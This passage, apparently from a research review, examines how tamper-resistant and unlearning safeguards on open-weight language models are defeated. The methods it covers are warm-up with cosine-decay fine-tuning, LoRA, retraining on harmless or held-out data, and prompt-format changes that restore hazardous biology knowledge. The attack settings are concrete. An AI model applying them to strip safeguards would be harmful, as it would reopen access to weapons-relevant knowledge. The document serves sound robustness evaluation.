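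Standard software also made the attacks on TAR generally more successful and less variable, but the reason is less clear. The cause must lie in the training, because the test takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, so the way a model phrases its answers cannot affect the result. Padding does not explain the change, since both the original program and Qi and colleagues left it out of the loss. The two programs set up the learning-rate schedule differently, which may be the cause, but the study does not test such differences one at a time.

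## Changing the learning-rate schedule and the fine-tuning method

Qi and colleagues also tested how the learning-rate schedule affects attacks on TAR. They started from the erratic 1,000-step attack, which used a 30-step warm-up followed by a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. They lengthened the warm-up to 100 steps, added a cosine decay, and changed nothing else. The modified attack largely restored WMDP-Bio accuracy every time.

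These settings imply the following learning rates, in units of 10⁻⁵:

| Step | No warm-up | 30-step warm-up, then constant | 100-step warm-up, then cosine decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 550 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The learning rates in the reliable attack add up to only about half the total of the schedule it replaced. Each version took roughly 8.8 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations to run.

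Qi and colleagues changed the warm-up and the decay together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. The new schedule was also fairly ordinary. RepNoise's developers had used cosine decay with a 10% warm-up in their own attacks, which would be 100 warm-up steps in a 1,000-step run.

### Why smaller first steps worked

To find out why TAR withstood some attacks, Qi and colleagues plotted the loss and the size of the gradient at each step. In the original attacks, the gradients were extremely large during the first few steps, and the loss rose sharply.

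They suspect that the defended model starts at a point where training on hazardous text produces very large gradients, so the attacker's first updates are too big and damage the model. The damaged model answers the WMDP questions no better than chance, so the defence appears to have held. If the first updates are small enough, the model survives them. Under the new schedule, the loss fell smoothly towards zero, with no initial spike.

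A toy model with a single weight w shows how the learning rate can determine whether the loss rises or falls. Suppose the loss is 50w², so the gradient is 100w, and training starts at w = 1, where the loss is 50. With a learning rate of 0.03, the first step moves w to −2 and the loss rises to 200. The next step moves w to 4 and the loss rises to 800. With a learning rate of 0.003, the first step moves w to 0.7 and the loss falls to 24.5. Both runs move w toward the minimum at 0, but the higher rate overshoots it by more each time.

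These attacks use AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients, so a gradient a hundred times larger does not produce an update a hundred times larger. On the first step, AdamW moves almost every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. But large gradients mean that the loss is changing steeply, so even a step of ordinary size can do damage. Smaller steps help whether the damage comes from unusually large updates or from a steep loss.

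TAR's training may have encouraged this kind of instability. All its simulated biology attacks began at the full learning rate and lasted 64 steps. Weights that make every such run fail can satisfy the training objective even if they still encode the biology knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had switched to an entropy loss so that TAR's resistance would last beyond the first few steps, but the plots by Qi and colleagues suggest that the released model's resistance still depended heavily on those steps.

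The developers interpret such curves differently. In a 1,000-step attack they plotted, the model spread its probability almost evenly over all possible tokens for about the first 200 steps. They present this as clear evidence that the training objective works as intended. It does work in the sense that it rewards high entropy during an attack, but the gentler schedule shows that an attacker can avoid getting stuck in that state.

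Tamirisa and colleagues also report that when TAR keeps accuracy on hazardous topics low after an attack, accuracy on general knowledge is low too, which supports the damage explanation. In preliminary experiments, many of the older defences kept general accuracy high after an attack. Tamirisa and colleagues consider the loss acceptable because preserving the model's abilities is the attacker's problem. They concede that ordinary users could also end up with fine-tuned models that perform poorly if their data happens to contain material from the forget set.

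An attacker can easily notice this kind of failure because the loss jumps within a few steps. They can then stop, reload the original weights and try a lower learning rate.

The explanation also accounts for an odd result in the 2025 TAR paper, where fine-tuning at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ raised WMDP-Bio accuracy to about 60% even without a warm-up. A 100-step warm-up reaches that rate at its tenth step. An attack that never exceeds it makes small updates throughout, including in the first few steps.

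Qi and colleagues offered their explanation as a suspicion and did not test it, for example by capping the size of the gradients. But they based the new schedule on it, so the schedule's success is some evidence for it. The attacker trained on biology text, so the experiment does not show whether the knowledge had survived in the weights or the attack taught it again. In either case, TAR had obstructed one way of optimising but had not stopped the attacker from obtaining the knowledge.

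### LoRA and the choice of learning rate

LoRA also gets past TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, reported in 2024 that a LoRA attack largely broke the defence, and it did so again when Qi and colleagues repeated it. The attack's settings matched those of one of the full-parameter attacks, apart from the use of LoRA. Tamirisa and colleagues used a rank of 16 and applied LoRA to seven weight matrices in every layer. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this makes about 42 million trainable parameters, or 0.5% of the total, so the most damaging of their attacks was also one of those that needed the least memory.

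The TAR paper cites the narrow range of simulated attacks as the cause, but LoRA's design suggests another possibility, which neither team tested. LoRA adds the product BA to each weight matrix, and B starts at zero. After the first AdamW step, the entries of B are about as large as the learning rate, and multiplying them by the small random entries of A makes the change to the full matrix smaller still. With common default settings, this step typically changes a weight by less than a tenth as much as full-parameter fine-tuning does at the same learning rate. LoRA's first updates may therefore be small enough to avoid the damage, even without a warm-up.

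*Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025), an MIT graduate thesis, also found TAR unreliable. Zhang attacked it with full-parameter fine-tuning and with parameter-efficient methods, which include LoRA. Models with TAR resisted tampering better than models without safeguards, but the same attack could succeed under some initialisations and fail under others. Full-parameter runs all start from the released weights, so "initialisations" presumably refers to random seeds in those runs. LoRA runs also start with a random A matrix. Zhang calls the inconsistency a critical security risk because one successful attack is enough for misuse.

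RepNoise is vulnerable to high learning rates, as Rosati and colleagues warned. Within the range they published, the rate made little difference. With 1,000 examples, the harmfulness score rose from 0.08 at the lowest rate to 0.11 at the highest. Qi and colleagues stayed within that range, so their results do not depend on this weakness.

A durability claim can reasonably exclude learning rates so high that they would ruin even an undefended model, but the developer should show this on the undefended baseline. If that model still writes fluently after training at 2 × 10⁻⁴, for instance, an attacker has no reason to stay below that rate.

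*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, states that even small changes in learning rate can make RepNoise collapse. It calls this sensitivity to training hyperparameters, so it probably means the learning rate the developer uses to train the defence, not the attacker's. Sensitivity to the developer's learning rate would be less serious because the developer can test the finished model before release, but it would make RepNoise harder to apply to a new model.

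TAR's simulated biology attacks used learning rates that differed by a factor of two, and the rates in the RepNoise tests differed by a factor of less than three. One defence failed at learning rates below its published range and the other can fail at rates above its range, so testers need to try rates well outside the published ranges in both directions.

### Why adaptive attacks overturn durability claims

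A developer may test only a small fraction of the attacks that a claim of tamper resistance covers. Tamirisa and colleagues tested 26 biology attacks, built from four arrangements of data, four optimisers, three learning rates, three schedules, three batch sizes and two fine-tuning methods. These options allow 864 combinations, of which the 26 attacks cover about 3%. LoRA, for example, was tested only with AdamW, a constant learning rate and one arrangement of data. None of the attacks used the schedule with 100 warm-up steps and cosine decay, although the 2025 paper cites the study that had used it to break TAR.

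Developers also use their list of test attacks while improving a defence. Tamirisa and colleagues chose many of their test attacks early in the project and added others that broke intermediate versions. This is a sensible way to build a defence, but it makes the test results weaker evidence. If a developer has adjusted a defence until it passes a test, passing is little evidence that it resists attacks the developer has not tried.

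The attacker also has the advantage of moving last. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out that the defender acts once, before release, while the attacker controls every later update. Someone who has the weights can run an attack, see where it goes wrong and design the next one accordingly, as Qi and colleagues did, and the defence cannot change in response.

Defences against adversarial examples had already failed in a similar way. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which Qi and colleagues cite, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on making gradients useless to standard attacks, for example by randomising them or making them explode or vanish. The adversarial examples still existed, and modified attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.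 TAR's exploding gradients closely resemble this pattern, although TAR's attacker changes the model's weights rather than an input.

By 2020, many developers were running adaptive attacks on their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences whose developers had tried to test them this way. A developer who has spent months on a defence may not be the best person to find its weak point, which is a good reason to give independent tests more weight.

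Zloczower and colleagues ran an even simpler attack, in which they only trained for longer. They followed older advice from work on adversarial examples to plot an attack's success against its length and check that doubling the length does not increase success. They surveyed fifteen defences and attacked six of them on four models at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run used LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs.

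All 72 models ended up more harmful than at release, with an average rise of 0.372 in StrongREJECT score. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished with scores within 0.013 of the undefended model's. But one defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models, and in several other runs the model became more harmful only as its general ability fell. A defence may also have slowed the attack without preventing the rise in harmfulness.

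Neither RepNoise nor TAR was among the six. Zloczower and colleagues also built the defended models themselves, using the original code where they could get it, so developers might object that some were built badly.

Developers can sometimes catch this kind of illusion themselves. *DETER* (2026) describes a method that suppresses a model's ability to predict medical text while the model learns from general text. The two kinds of training can share the optimiser's running statistics on past gradients or keep separate ones. Sharing them made the suppression look stronger at the end of training, but nearly all of the extra effect disappeared within the first few steps of an attack.

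### Patching one weakness at a time

Tamirisa and colleagues argue that developers can close gaps in TAR by training it against the attacks that exploit them. They cite the patch against attacks that combined hazardous and harmless text. In the 2025 version, the test attack trained on the forget set for 40% of its 500 steps and then on the retain set. The simulated attack used in training lasted 64 steps and used the two datasets in the opposite order. The patch carried over to the test attack despite these differences, which is a good sign for the method.

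They have not shown that the same remedy works for LoRA, which the simulated attacks in the 2025 version still left out.

A long warm-up would be awkward to add because the current simulation stops at step 64. A 100-step warm-up would have reached only 64% of its peak learning rate by then, so the simulation would end before the attack reached full strength. The developer could simulate longer attacks, which would take more computing, or compress the schedule and hope that the resistance carries over to the full-length version.

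Each added attack also leaves fewer training rounds for the others. With 750 rounds and six simulated attacks, each attack gets about 125 rounds if TAR samples them equally often. With 24 attacks, each would get about 31. The successful patch suggests that training against one attack may also protect against similar ones, but nobody has measured how much.

The refusal version of TAR adds to the doubt, because covering the right learning rates in training was not enough to protect it. Its simulated attacks did include the low rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and all five test attacks updated every weight at rates within the simulated range. Jailbreaks still succeeded about 64% of the time after the attacks. The defence may have failed because the test used a different dataset from the training.

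Even a successful patch protects only later releases, because anyone with a copy of the vulnerable model can keep using it. A patch helps most when the new model is more capable than the old one, since attackers then have a reason to want the new model.

### What remains of the cost after publication

A more modest reply is that an imperfect defence still makes misuse more expensive, especially for people with little skill. Qi and colleagues accept that this may be true in some cases. How long the benefit lasts depends on where the cost comes from:

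total cost = cost of finding settings that work + cost of the final run

Suppose each fine-tuning run costs $50 and an attacker tries 20 settings that fail before finding one that works. The attacker pays $1,050 in total, including the final run. Once the attacker publishes the working setting, everyone else pays only $50. A defence that only makes working settings hard to find therefore loses most of its value as soon as one person shares them.

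Attackers no longer need to search for a way around TAR, because published papers describe both the LoRA weakness and the gentler schedule. Even without those papers, a beginner who knew nothing about TAR might soon have tried one or the other, since LoRA is a common choice for people with limited GPU memory and warm-up followed by cosine decay is a standard schedule.

Attackers can also share the result of the final run, and anyone who downloads it can skip the fine-tuning. The 42 million numbers from a LoRA attack on Llama 3 fit in a file of about 84 megabytes at two bytes per number.

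Until someone posts such a file, each attacker still has to do their own fine-tuning run. The undefended Llama model answers the WMDP-Bio questions without any fine-tuning, while the attacks that broke TAR ran for hundreds of steps. TAR may therefore require some extra compute even from an attacker who knows the best settings. A developer should report this amount of compute, because publishing the settings does not reduce it.

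*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a defence meant to keep training compute-intensive for every attacker. Its developers tried fine-tuning the locked model at four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. At the highest rate, training failed completely on the locked model but worked normally on the unlocked one. An attacker can avoid this failure by choosing a lower rate, as with TAR. But at 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, the locked model learned more slowly than the unlocked one and levelled off at a higher loss. The gap remained even at the attacker's best rate.

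The developers would also supply software that can run the locked model but not train it. An attacker would have to write the training code, and the design would still make gradients require more computation. One person could write that code and share it, but the slower training and extra computation would affect every attacker who fine-tunes the model. The results on slower training come from the developers' own comparison of learning rates. An independent tester could start with the changes that defeated TAR, a longer warm-up and LoRA.

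## Fine-tuning on different or harmless data

In the attacks on TAR described so far, Qi and colleagues trained the model on its forget set, so the recovered accuracy could come from knowledge that survived or from knowledge learned during the attack. Fine-tuning on text that lacks the knowledge can distinguish the two. Qi and colleagues tried this on RepNoise and TAR, and three other groups tried it mainly on older unlearning methods.

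### From recovery to suppression

The argument has three premises:

1. If knowledge is missing from a model's weights, fine-tuning on text that also lacks it will not produce it.
2. The fine-tuning text lacks the knowledge.
3. After the fine-tuning, the model has the knowledge.

It follows that the weights already held the knowledge, so the defence had only suppressed it.

An attacker who wants to restore knowledge that has been removed from a model has to find hazardous text and train the model until it learns the contents, but if the knowledge is only suppressed, a few harmless examples may be enough. A well-meaning user could supply those by accident. Li and colleagues argue for unlearning on the grounds that a clever prompt cannot draw out what a model does not know, and this argument also depends on the knowledge having been removed.

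The argument's weak premise is that the fine-tuning text lacks the hazardous knowledge. The text might state some of the test answers or give background from which a model can work them out. Practice on multiple-choice questions can also help a model rule out implausible options, which raises its score without any hazardous knowledge. The best check is to give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge and see whether its score rises too.

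If the knowledge does not come back, the result is harder to interpret, because the knowledge may be gone or the tester may have picked text or settings that failed to bring it out. The argument also doesn't apply to ordinary refusal training, because developers who use it don't claim that the model has lost any knowledge.

### Harmless data against RepNoise and TAR

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the released RepNoise model on two sets of 100 harmless examples. One set gave the model a new identity as an "absolutely obedient agent" and showed it complying with ordinary requests. The other contained examples from the Alpaca instructions that an earlier method had selected as likely to damage safety training. Each attack made 25 passes over its examples in batches of 64, which implies about 50 steps, and used less computation than RepNoise's own test attack with 10,000 harmful examples. The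 attacks largely restored the model's ability to answer harmful questions from three separate sets.

One set trained the model to obey, and the other consisted of examples chosen because they tend to weaken safeguards, so the result is little guide to how often an ordinary user would break RepNoise by accident. Qi and colleagues also put the test questions into the prompt format of the training examples, which may account for some of the change. But neither the training data nor the format supplies the content of a harmful answer. RepNoise's developers had written that it works by "removing information about harmful representations", and a hundred harmless replies could not have restored that information if it had been removed.

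The developers could answer that many harmful questions require only ordinary knowledge, which RepNoise was supposed to preserve, so there was never a separate body of information to delete. This is a fair point about refusal, but to make it, they would have to drop the claim that RepNoise removes harmful information.

To test TAR, Qi and colleagues kept the gentler learning-rate schedule that had worked reliably and replaced the forget set with 42,426 passages from the retain set. After 1,000 steps, the model had largely recovered its WMDP-Bio accuracy, both with the developers' training program and with standard software. The attack took nearly three times as much computation as the same number of steps on the forget set, but an attacker with no hazardous text could still have run it.

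It is less certain that these passages were free of relevant biology. TAR's developers found many biology passages in their first model's retain set and removed them before training the second. The attack text also differed slightly from the set TAR had trained on, which mixed such passages with general instruction data. Searching the passages for answers to WMDP questions would show how many they contained. Test-taking practice is an unlikely explanation, because the attack trained the model to continue text, not to choose among four options.

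### Ten examples from the retain set

A much smaller dataset cannot contain many answers, even if nobody has checked it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked three defended versions of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model. One used RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards a random vector. Another used NPO, an unlearning method that treats hazardous answers as examples of what not to write. The third, included as a comparison, used DPO, a common form of safety training that teaches the model to prefer a refusal.

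The undefended model scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio. The attack ran LoRA fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set for three epochs with a batch size of one, for a total of 30 steps.

| Defence | WMDP-Bio before attack | After 10 retain-set examples | Share of the lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

The attack lowered general knowledge scores by less than two points. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully. NPO held up best, but it had also reduced the model's general ability more than RMU had.

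The retain set for biology consists of general biology text that leaves out the hazardous topics but shares their vocabulary, so Łucki and colleagues go too far in calling the ten examples unrelated. The examples also differed between the models. For NPO and DPO, the attackers turned the text into multiple-choice questions with the correct answers, so some of these two models' gain may come from training on the test's format.

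The RMU model was trained on plain text and recovered the most, so test practice cannot explain its result. Learning new material from the passages cannot explain it either. The model's score rose by 31.7 points, or about 400 of the 1,273 questions, while the ten passages were at most 1,024 tokens each, which is roughly 25 tokens for every extra correct answer. Even text written to supply the answers could hardly fit 400 of them into that space, and these passages came from a set chosen to exclude hazardous material.

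In the same study, Łucki and colleagues also attacked the models without any training. They compared the activations of the original and defended models to find the direction in which the defence had shifted them at each layer, then removed that component while the defended model ran. The RMU model then scored 64.7%, slightly above the undefended one. Its weights had not changed, so they must have held the knowledge. The same attack raised the NPO and DPO models to only 45.1% and 50.7%, so the evidence that the defence suppressed knowledge rather than removing it is strongest for RMU.

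### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took both the training text and the test questions from material the model was supposed to forget, but chose the text so that it could not help with the questions.

They start from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterwards. The method has removed the answer if

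I( U(θ); Y ) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a method has truly removed that fact, the finished weights would look the same, apart from chance, in a world where the right answer was 1949. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack.

Suppose a model has unlearned two facts, that Pac-Man came out in 1980 and that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975. An attacker trains it on the Pac-Man date and then asks when Juan Carlos became king. The first date gives no clue to the second, so if the model picks the right year, it either guessed or still had the answer in its weights. Repeating the test with many facts rules out guessing.

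Each of their datasets had 785 facts in five groups of 157. They unlearned all five groups, retrained the model on four of them (628 facts, called T) and tested it on the remaining group (V). The possible outcomes are:

| What the weights held before retraining | Accuracy on T afterwards | Accuracy on V afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the model never learned the facts | Rises | Stays near 25% |
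| Nothing, because unlearning removed the facts | Rises | Stays near 25% |
| The facts, in suppressed form | Rises | Returns towards its original level |

Accuracy on T always rises because the attacker trains the model on those answers, so testing on the same facts used for training cannot show whether the model recovered them or learned them afresh. Accuracy on V rises substantially only if the weights still hold the facts. Retraining on T can recover suppressed facts in V because the unlearning method treated both sets alike, so undoing its effect on one tends to undo it on the other.

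Practice with 628 multiple-choice questions would teach the test format equally well to a model that had never seen the facts. Deeb and Roger ran that control with randomly generated names and birth years, which Llama 3 had never learned. After training on T, the model scored at most 31.2% on V. This is compatible with guessing, since a guessing model's score on 157 questions has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points and 31.2% was the highest result they could get. Test practice was therefore worth at most about six points.

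They also ran the opposite control, on a model that certainly still held the facts. They taught Llama 3 a set of birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning to only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, although the layers that had learned the birthdays were untouched. Retraining on T quickly brought accuracy on V back to 83%. The test can therefore detect suppressed knowledge, at least in this artificial case.

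### What Deeb and Roger recovered

They applied the test to three methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the loss on the facts to forget while lowering it on other text. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on material the model should keep fell by no more than 5%. The attack ran for six epochs at each of six learning rates and kept the best result. They measured success by

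recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods on tests of knowledge from the model's original training: the dates of twentieth-century events, general academic questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Unlearning more aggressively did not prevent recovery. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce the model to guessing on material it should have kept, retraining recovered much of the knowledge about dates that RMU was meant to remove.

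The recovery rate does not correct for guessing. If the original model scores 70%, a model that guesses would score 25% and have a recovery rate of 36% rather than zero. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%. That is 81% of the original model's advantage over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge.

For the birthdays, however, gradient difference and training on wrong answers had recovery rates under 35%, close to what guessing would produce, though RMU's was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short extra round of fine-tuning are stored more superficially and are easier to erase. If so, a developer who tests an unlearning method on freshly taught facts will overestimate how well it removes knowledge from pretraining. The low recovery rates also make the high ones more credible, since they show that the test does not detect suppressed knowledge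 in every case.

An earlier version of the paper reported recovery on the birthdays as well. A conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, and a few names turned out to appear more than once with different birthdays, which undermined the split because it relies on the facts being independent. Replacing the duplicates reversed the result for those two methods.

Independence between the training and test facts is easy to guarantee for invented birthdays and harder for real knowledge. Deeb and Roger had no version of Llama 3 without the WMDP facts to use as a control, so they relied on filtering. They cut 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785 by removing similar ones, and checked by hand that the closest remaining pairs did not concern the same facts. The design also suits facts better than skills, because a skill such as programming does not divide into independent halves, one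 for training and one for a fair test.

They also tested RepNoise, using a model its developers supplied and splitting its harmful-question data into groups with little overlap. After they searched longer over learning rates and training lengths, the defended model did as well on the held-out questions as the original model did after the same retraining. This is another independent failure for RepNoise, and it makes the objection about hand-picked harmless examples less important.

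### How closely the text must relate

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, studied how much the choice of fine-tuning text matters. They trained a model to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then made it unlearn the lists. Next, they fine-tuned it on various texts that never mentioned Mark and counted how often it produced the pair again.

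| Text used for fine-tuning | Pair recovered |
|---|---|
| English names, ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English women's names | 20% |
| Japanese text, ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| No fine-tuning | 0% |

Recovery also depended on the strength of the original association. After 17 steps of fine-tuning, the model recovered the pair 100% of the time if the pair had originally appeared seven times per list, 23% of the time if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. Hu and colleagues explain that common unlearning methods make each word less likely but leave the links between words in place, so relearning one word also brings back the other.

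Fine-tuning on related text is the strongest attack, but such text is also the most likely to contain or imply the answers, so recovery is weaker evidence that unlearning only suppressed the knowledge. Hu and colleagues tried several ways to exclude the answers. In one experiment, they used a benchmark about invented authors, removed every example that mentioned a particular book by each author, and fine-tuned the unlearned model on examples about the other books. When the unlearning had been light, the model then produced the missing titles more than 70% of the time. It is unlikely to have deduced them, since the authors are fictitious. Recovery was less frequent after heavier unlearning or more than 40 steps of fine-tuning.

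For hazardous knowledge, they collected public articles related to 15 WMDP questions and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background, without direct answers to any test question. They then put 70 WMDP questions to the models without the answer options and had a language model rate the replies from 1 to 10. These are the results for versions of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned through LoRA:

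| Unlearning method | Original model | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.2 |
| Gradient difference | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.2 |
| NPO | 5.92 | 1.0 | 5.08 |

Each model regained about 83% to 85% of the points it had lost. Unlearning that updated all the weights was vulnerable too; in one case the rating rose from 1.27 to 6.2.

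These ratings are weaker evidence than accuracy on held-out facts. The unlearned models often wrote gibberish, which gets the lowest rating regardless of what the model knows. Fine-tuning on any fluent English could make the writing coherent again and raise the rating, even if some of the answers were wrong. However, the models had to write their own answers, so the ratings did not improve because of practice with multiple-choice questions.

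Hu and colleagues also found that a model unlearned with RMU recovered on multiple-choice questions but could not complete sentences about the same material. RMU's high multiple-choice scores after attack therefore show that the knowledge survived, but not that the attacked model can explain it.

### Unlearning methods said to pass

Developers have responded with methods meant to survive this kind of attack. One approach is based on the idea that small changes to a model's weights can undo unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 survey, describes a remedy called sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains the model so that the unlearning still holds when the weights change slightly.

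Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, independently evaluated this remedy with Deeb and Roger's test. The remedy sometimes reduced recovery slightly, but this benefit often came with a loss of general ability.

They offer another explanation of why forgetting reverses. A model's internal activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The directions with the most variation tend to reflect patterns that many texts share, while the rest carry details of particular texts. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the activations along the high-variation directions, and that relearning often reverses over 90% of those changes. Their simplified theory gives the share recovered along direction k as

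recovery ≈ 1 − exp( −c × σₖ² × T )

where σₖ² is the variance in that direction, T is the number of attack steps and c is a constant. If an attack recovers 90% along one direction, it recovers only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Unlearning that acts on the low-variance directions should therefore last longer.

Xiao and colleagues tested CIR, a method Sondej and Yang introduced in 2025 that strips the dominant directions out of each unlearning update. They added a related method of their own, MCU, which strips those directions out of the loss. "MLP Breaking" in the table is an unlearning method that pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values. The attack trained the models on 80% of the facts, and the test used the other 20%.

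| Method on Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 64.0% | not applicable |
| RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU with CIR | 63.7% | 27.9% | 47.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The combination of MLP Breaking and CIR comes close to passing on biology and hardly affects general knowledge. The researchers who reported this favourable result did not develop CIR, but they had a stake in it because their own best results build on it. On cybersecurity questions, the score for the same combination rose from 20.2% to 37.2%, against 57.6% for the original model, so a good deal of that knowledge had survived. Adding MCU lowered the 37.2% to 31.6%, though the MCU results come from its developers.

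The claims for two other methods also rest on their developers' tests. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports that its method kept accuracy below 40% after five epochs of relearning on similar but distinct data, while most other methods reached about 50%. Guessing scored about 35%, so even those other methods ended only about 15 points above chance. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that its method held up against retraining on two benchmarks, one of them the set of invented authors. Models have to learn about those authors through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that knowledge learned this way can be unusually easy to remove.

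*Erase or Hide?* also draws attention to scores below chance. In a test of a model's internal layers where guessing would score 50%, a model that had unlearned through gradient difference scored about 20%. Reversing its answers would make about 80% of them correct, so the information was still there.

A low score after the attack could mean that MCU removed the facts, or that they remain in the model, each hidden in a different place. Deeb and Roger warn that in the second case, retraining on some facts may fail to revive others. Their warning could apply to MCU because it deliberately avoids the directions that many texts share and works on those that carry the details of particular texts. A tester could check by teaching the model the held-out facts directly and comparing its learning speed with that of a model that never knew them. Faster learning would suggest that traces remained.

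Even removing the knowledge completely would not make a safeguard durable against someone who has the missing text, because models trained from the start on filtered data can still learn from hazardous documents later. A developer who reports a good result on held-out facts should also report how many training steps the model withstands when the attacker trains on the forbidden facts.

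## Changing the prompt and checking what the test measures

The WMDP-Bio scores given so far for TAR all come from one way of asking the questions and one way of reading the answers. Qi and colleagues changed both for the first biology model that TAR's developers released, and the model's score rose from about 25% to above 45% without any fine-tuning.

### The same questions in chat format

In the standard format, the model receives a plain block of text containing the question, four lettered options and the word "Answer:". Chat models such as Llama 3 learn to converse from text in a chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Qi and colleagues put the standard question, unchanged, inside Llama 3's template. They also added the start-of-text token, which the standard test leaves out.

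The model now mostly answered in sentences. Either GPT-4o or human readers identified the option given in each reply, and replies with no identifiable option counted as wrong. Accuracy was above 45% in all three runs with both methods.

An appendix to the study shows how much the prompt mattered by itself. These scores all use the standard way of reading answers, which takes the most probable of the letters A to D:

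| Prompt format | Undefended Llama 3 | First TAR biology model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.1% | 24.0% |
| Standard with start token | 73.2% | 39.8% |
| Chat template | 56.5% | 30.0% |
| Chat template with start token | 50.2% | 35.4% |

Adding a single marker, which carries no information about biology, raised the TAR model's score by almost 16 points. In the last row, the TAR model scored 35.4% when its answers were taken from the probabilities of the answer letters, but over 45% when people or GPT-4o read its full replies to the same prompts. The scoring method therefore changed the result by more than nine points.

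### Why letters and sentences disagree

The standard method needs only the model's prediction for the next token, so it takes little compute and requires no judge. It works well when the model is about to write a letter. If the model is instead about to write "The correct answer is C", the word "The" might have a probability of 97%, leaving B with 0.9%, C with 0.4% and the other two letters with less. The method then records B, although the model would have answered C. This probably explains why the undefended model lost 23 points when Qi and colleagues added the chat template to a prompt with the start token, even though it had not forgotten any biology.

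Researchers knew about this problem before TAR. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores heavily misrepresent what chat models write and depend more on the prompt format. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers are more robust to prompt changes, except in a model whose first token already agreed with its text. Both recommend reading the text. Unlearning research has been slow to adopt this practice. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) notes that tests for whether a capability is gone have mostly used multiple choice, and *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) still scores WMDP by the most probable option.

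Written answers can also give the lower score. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examined an attack that searches for a string of 100 tokens to put before each question. Accuracy was 53.9% from letter probabilities but 26.3% from the model's written answers. They also scored fine-tuning attacks by the average probability of each answer's full text. Attacks that had restored the letter scores restored these scores less, especially for models unlearned with NPO. Some of the recovery that Łucki and colleagues reported for NPO may therefore be limited to picking letters.

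A prompt that raises the score is evidence of retained knowledge only if the prompt does not supply the answers. Feng and colleagues estimate that a 100-token string can carry about 1,500 bits, and that encoding the correct answers to 55% of the test takes about 1,430. This doesn't prove that a given string contains answers, and the attackers had optimised theirs on fewer than ten questions. But Feng and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on the test and used it to find a string that raised the ordinary version's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. This objection doesn't apply to the chat template, because its markers are the same for every question and nobody chose them to improve the score.

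### Poems, translations and Hindi filler

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tried many more prompts on eight methods, including TAR and RepNoise. They had a language model rewrite the WMDP-Bio questions as conversations or poems, translate them, or remove their technical terms. In other tests, they put irrelevant text before the question.

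One method, ELM, failed unexpectedly. An ELM version of Zephyr-7B scored about 30% on the original questions, but 57% when they followed a passage of meaningless Hindi. The undefended model scored 66.5%. English or Latin filler raised the ELM model's score to only about 40%. Jang and colleagues do not know why Hindi works so well, but the filler cannot have taught the model virology. The other seven methods showed no comparable jump.

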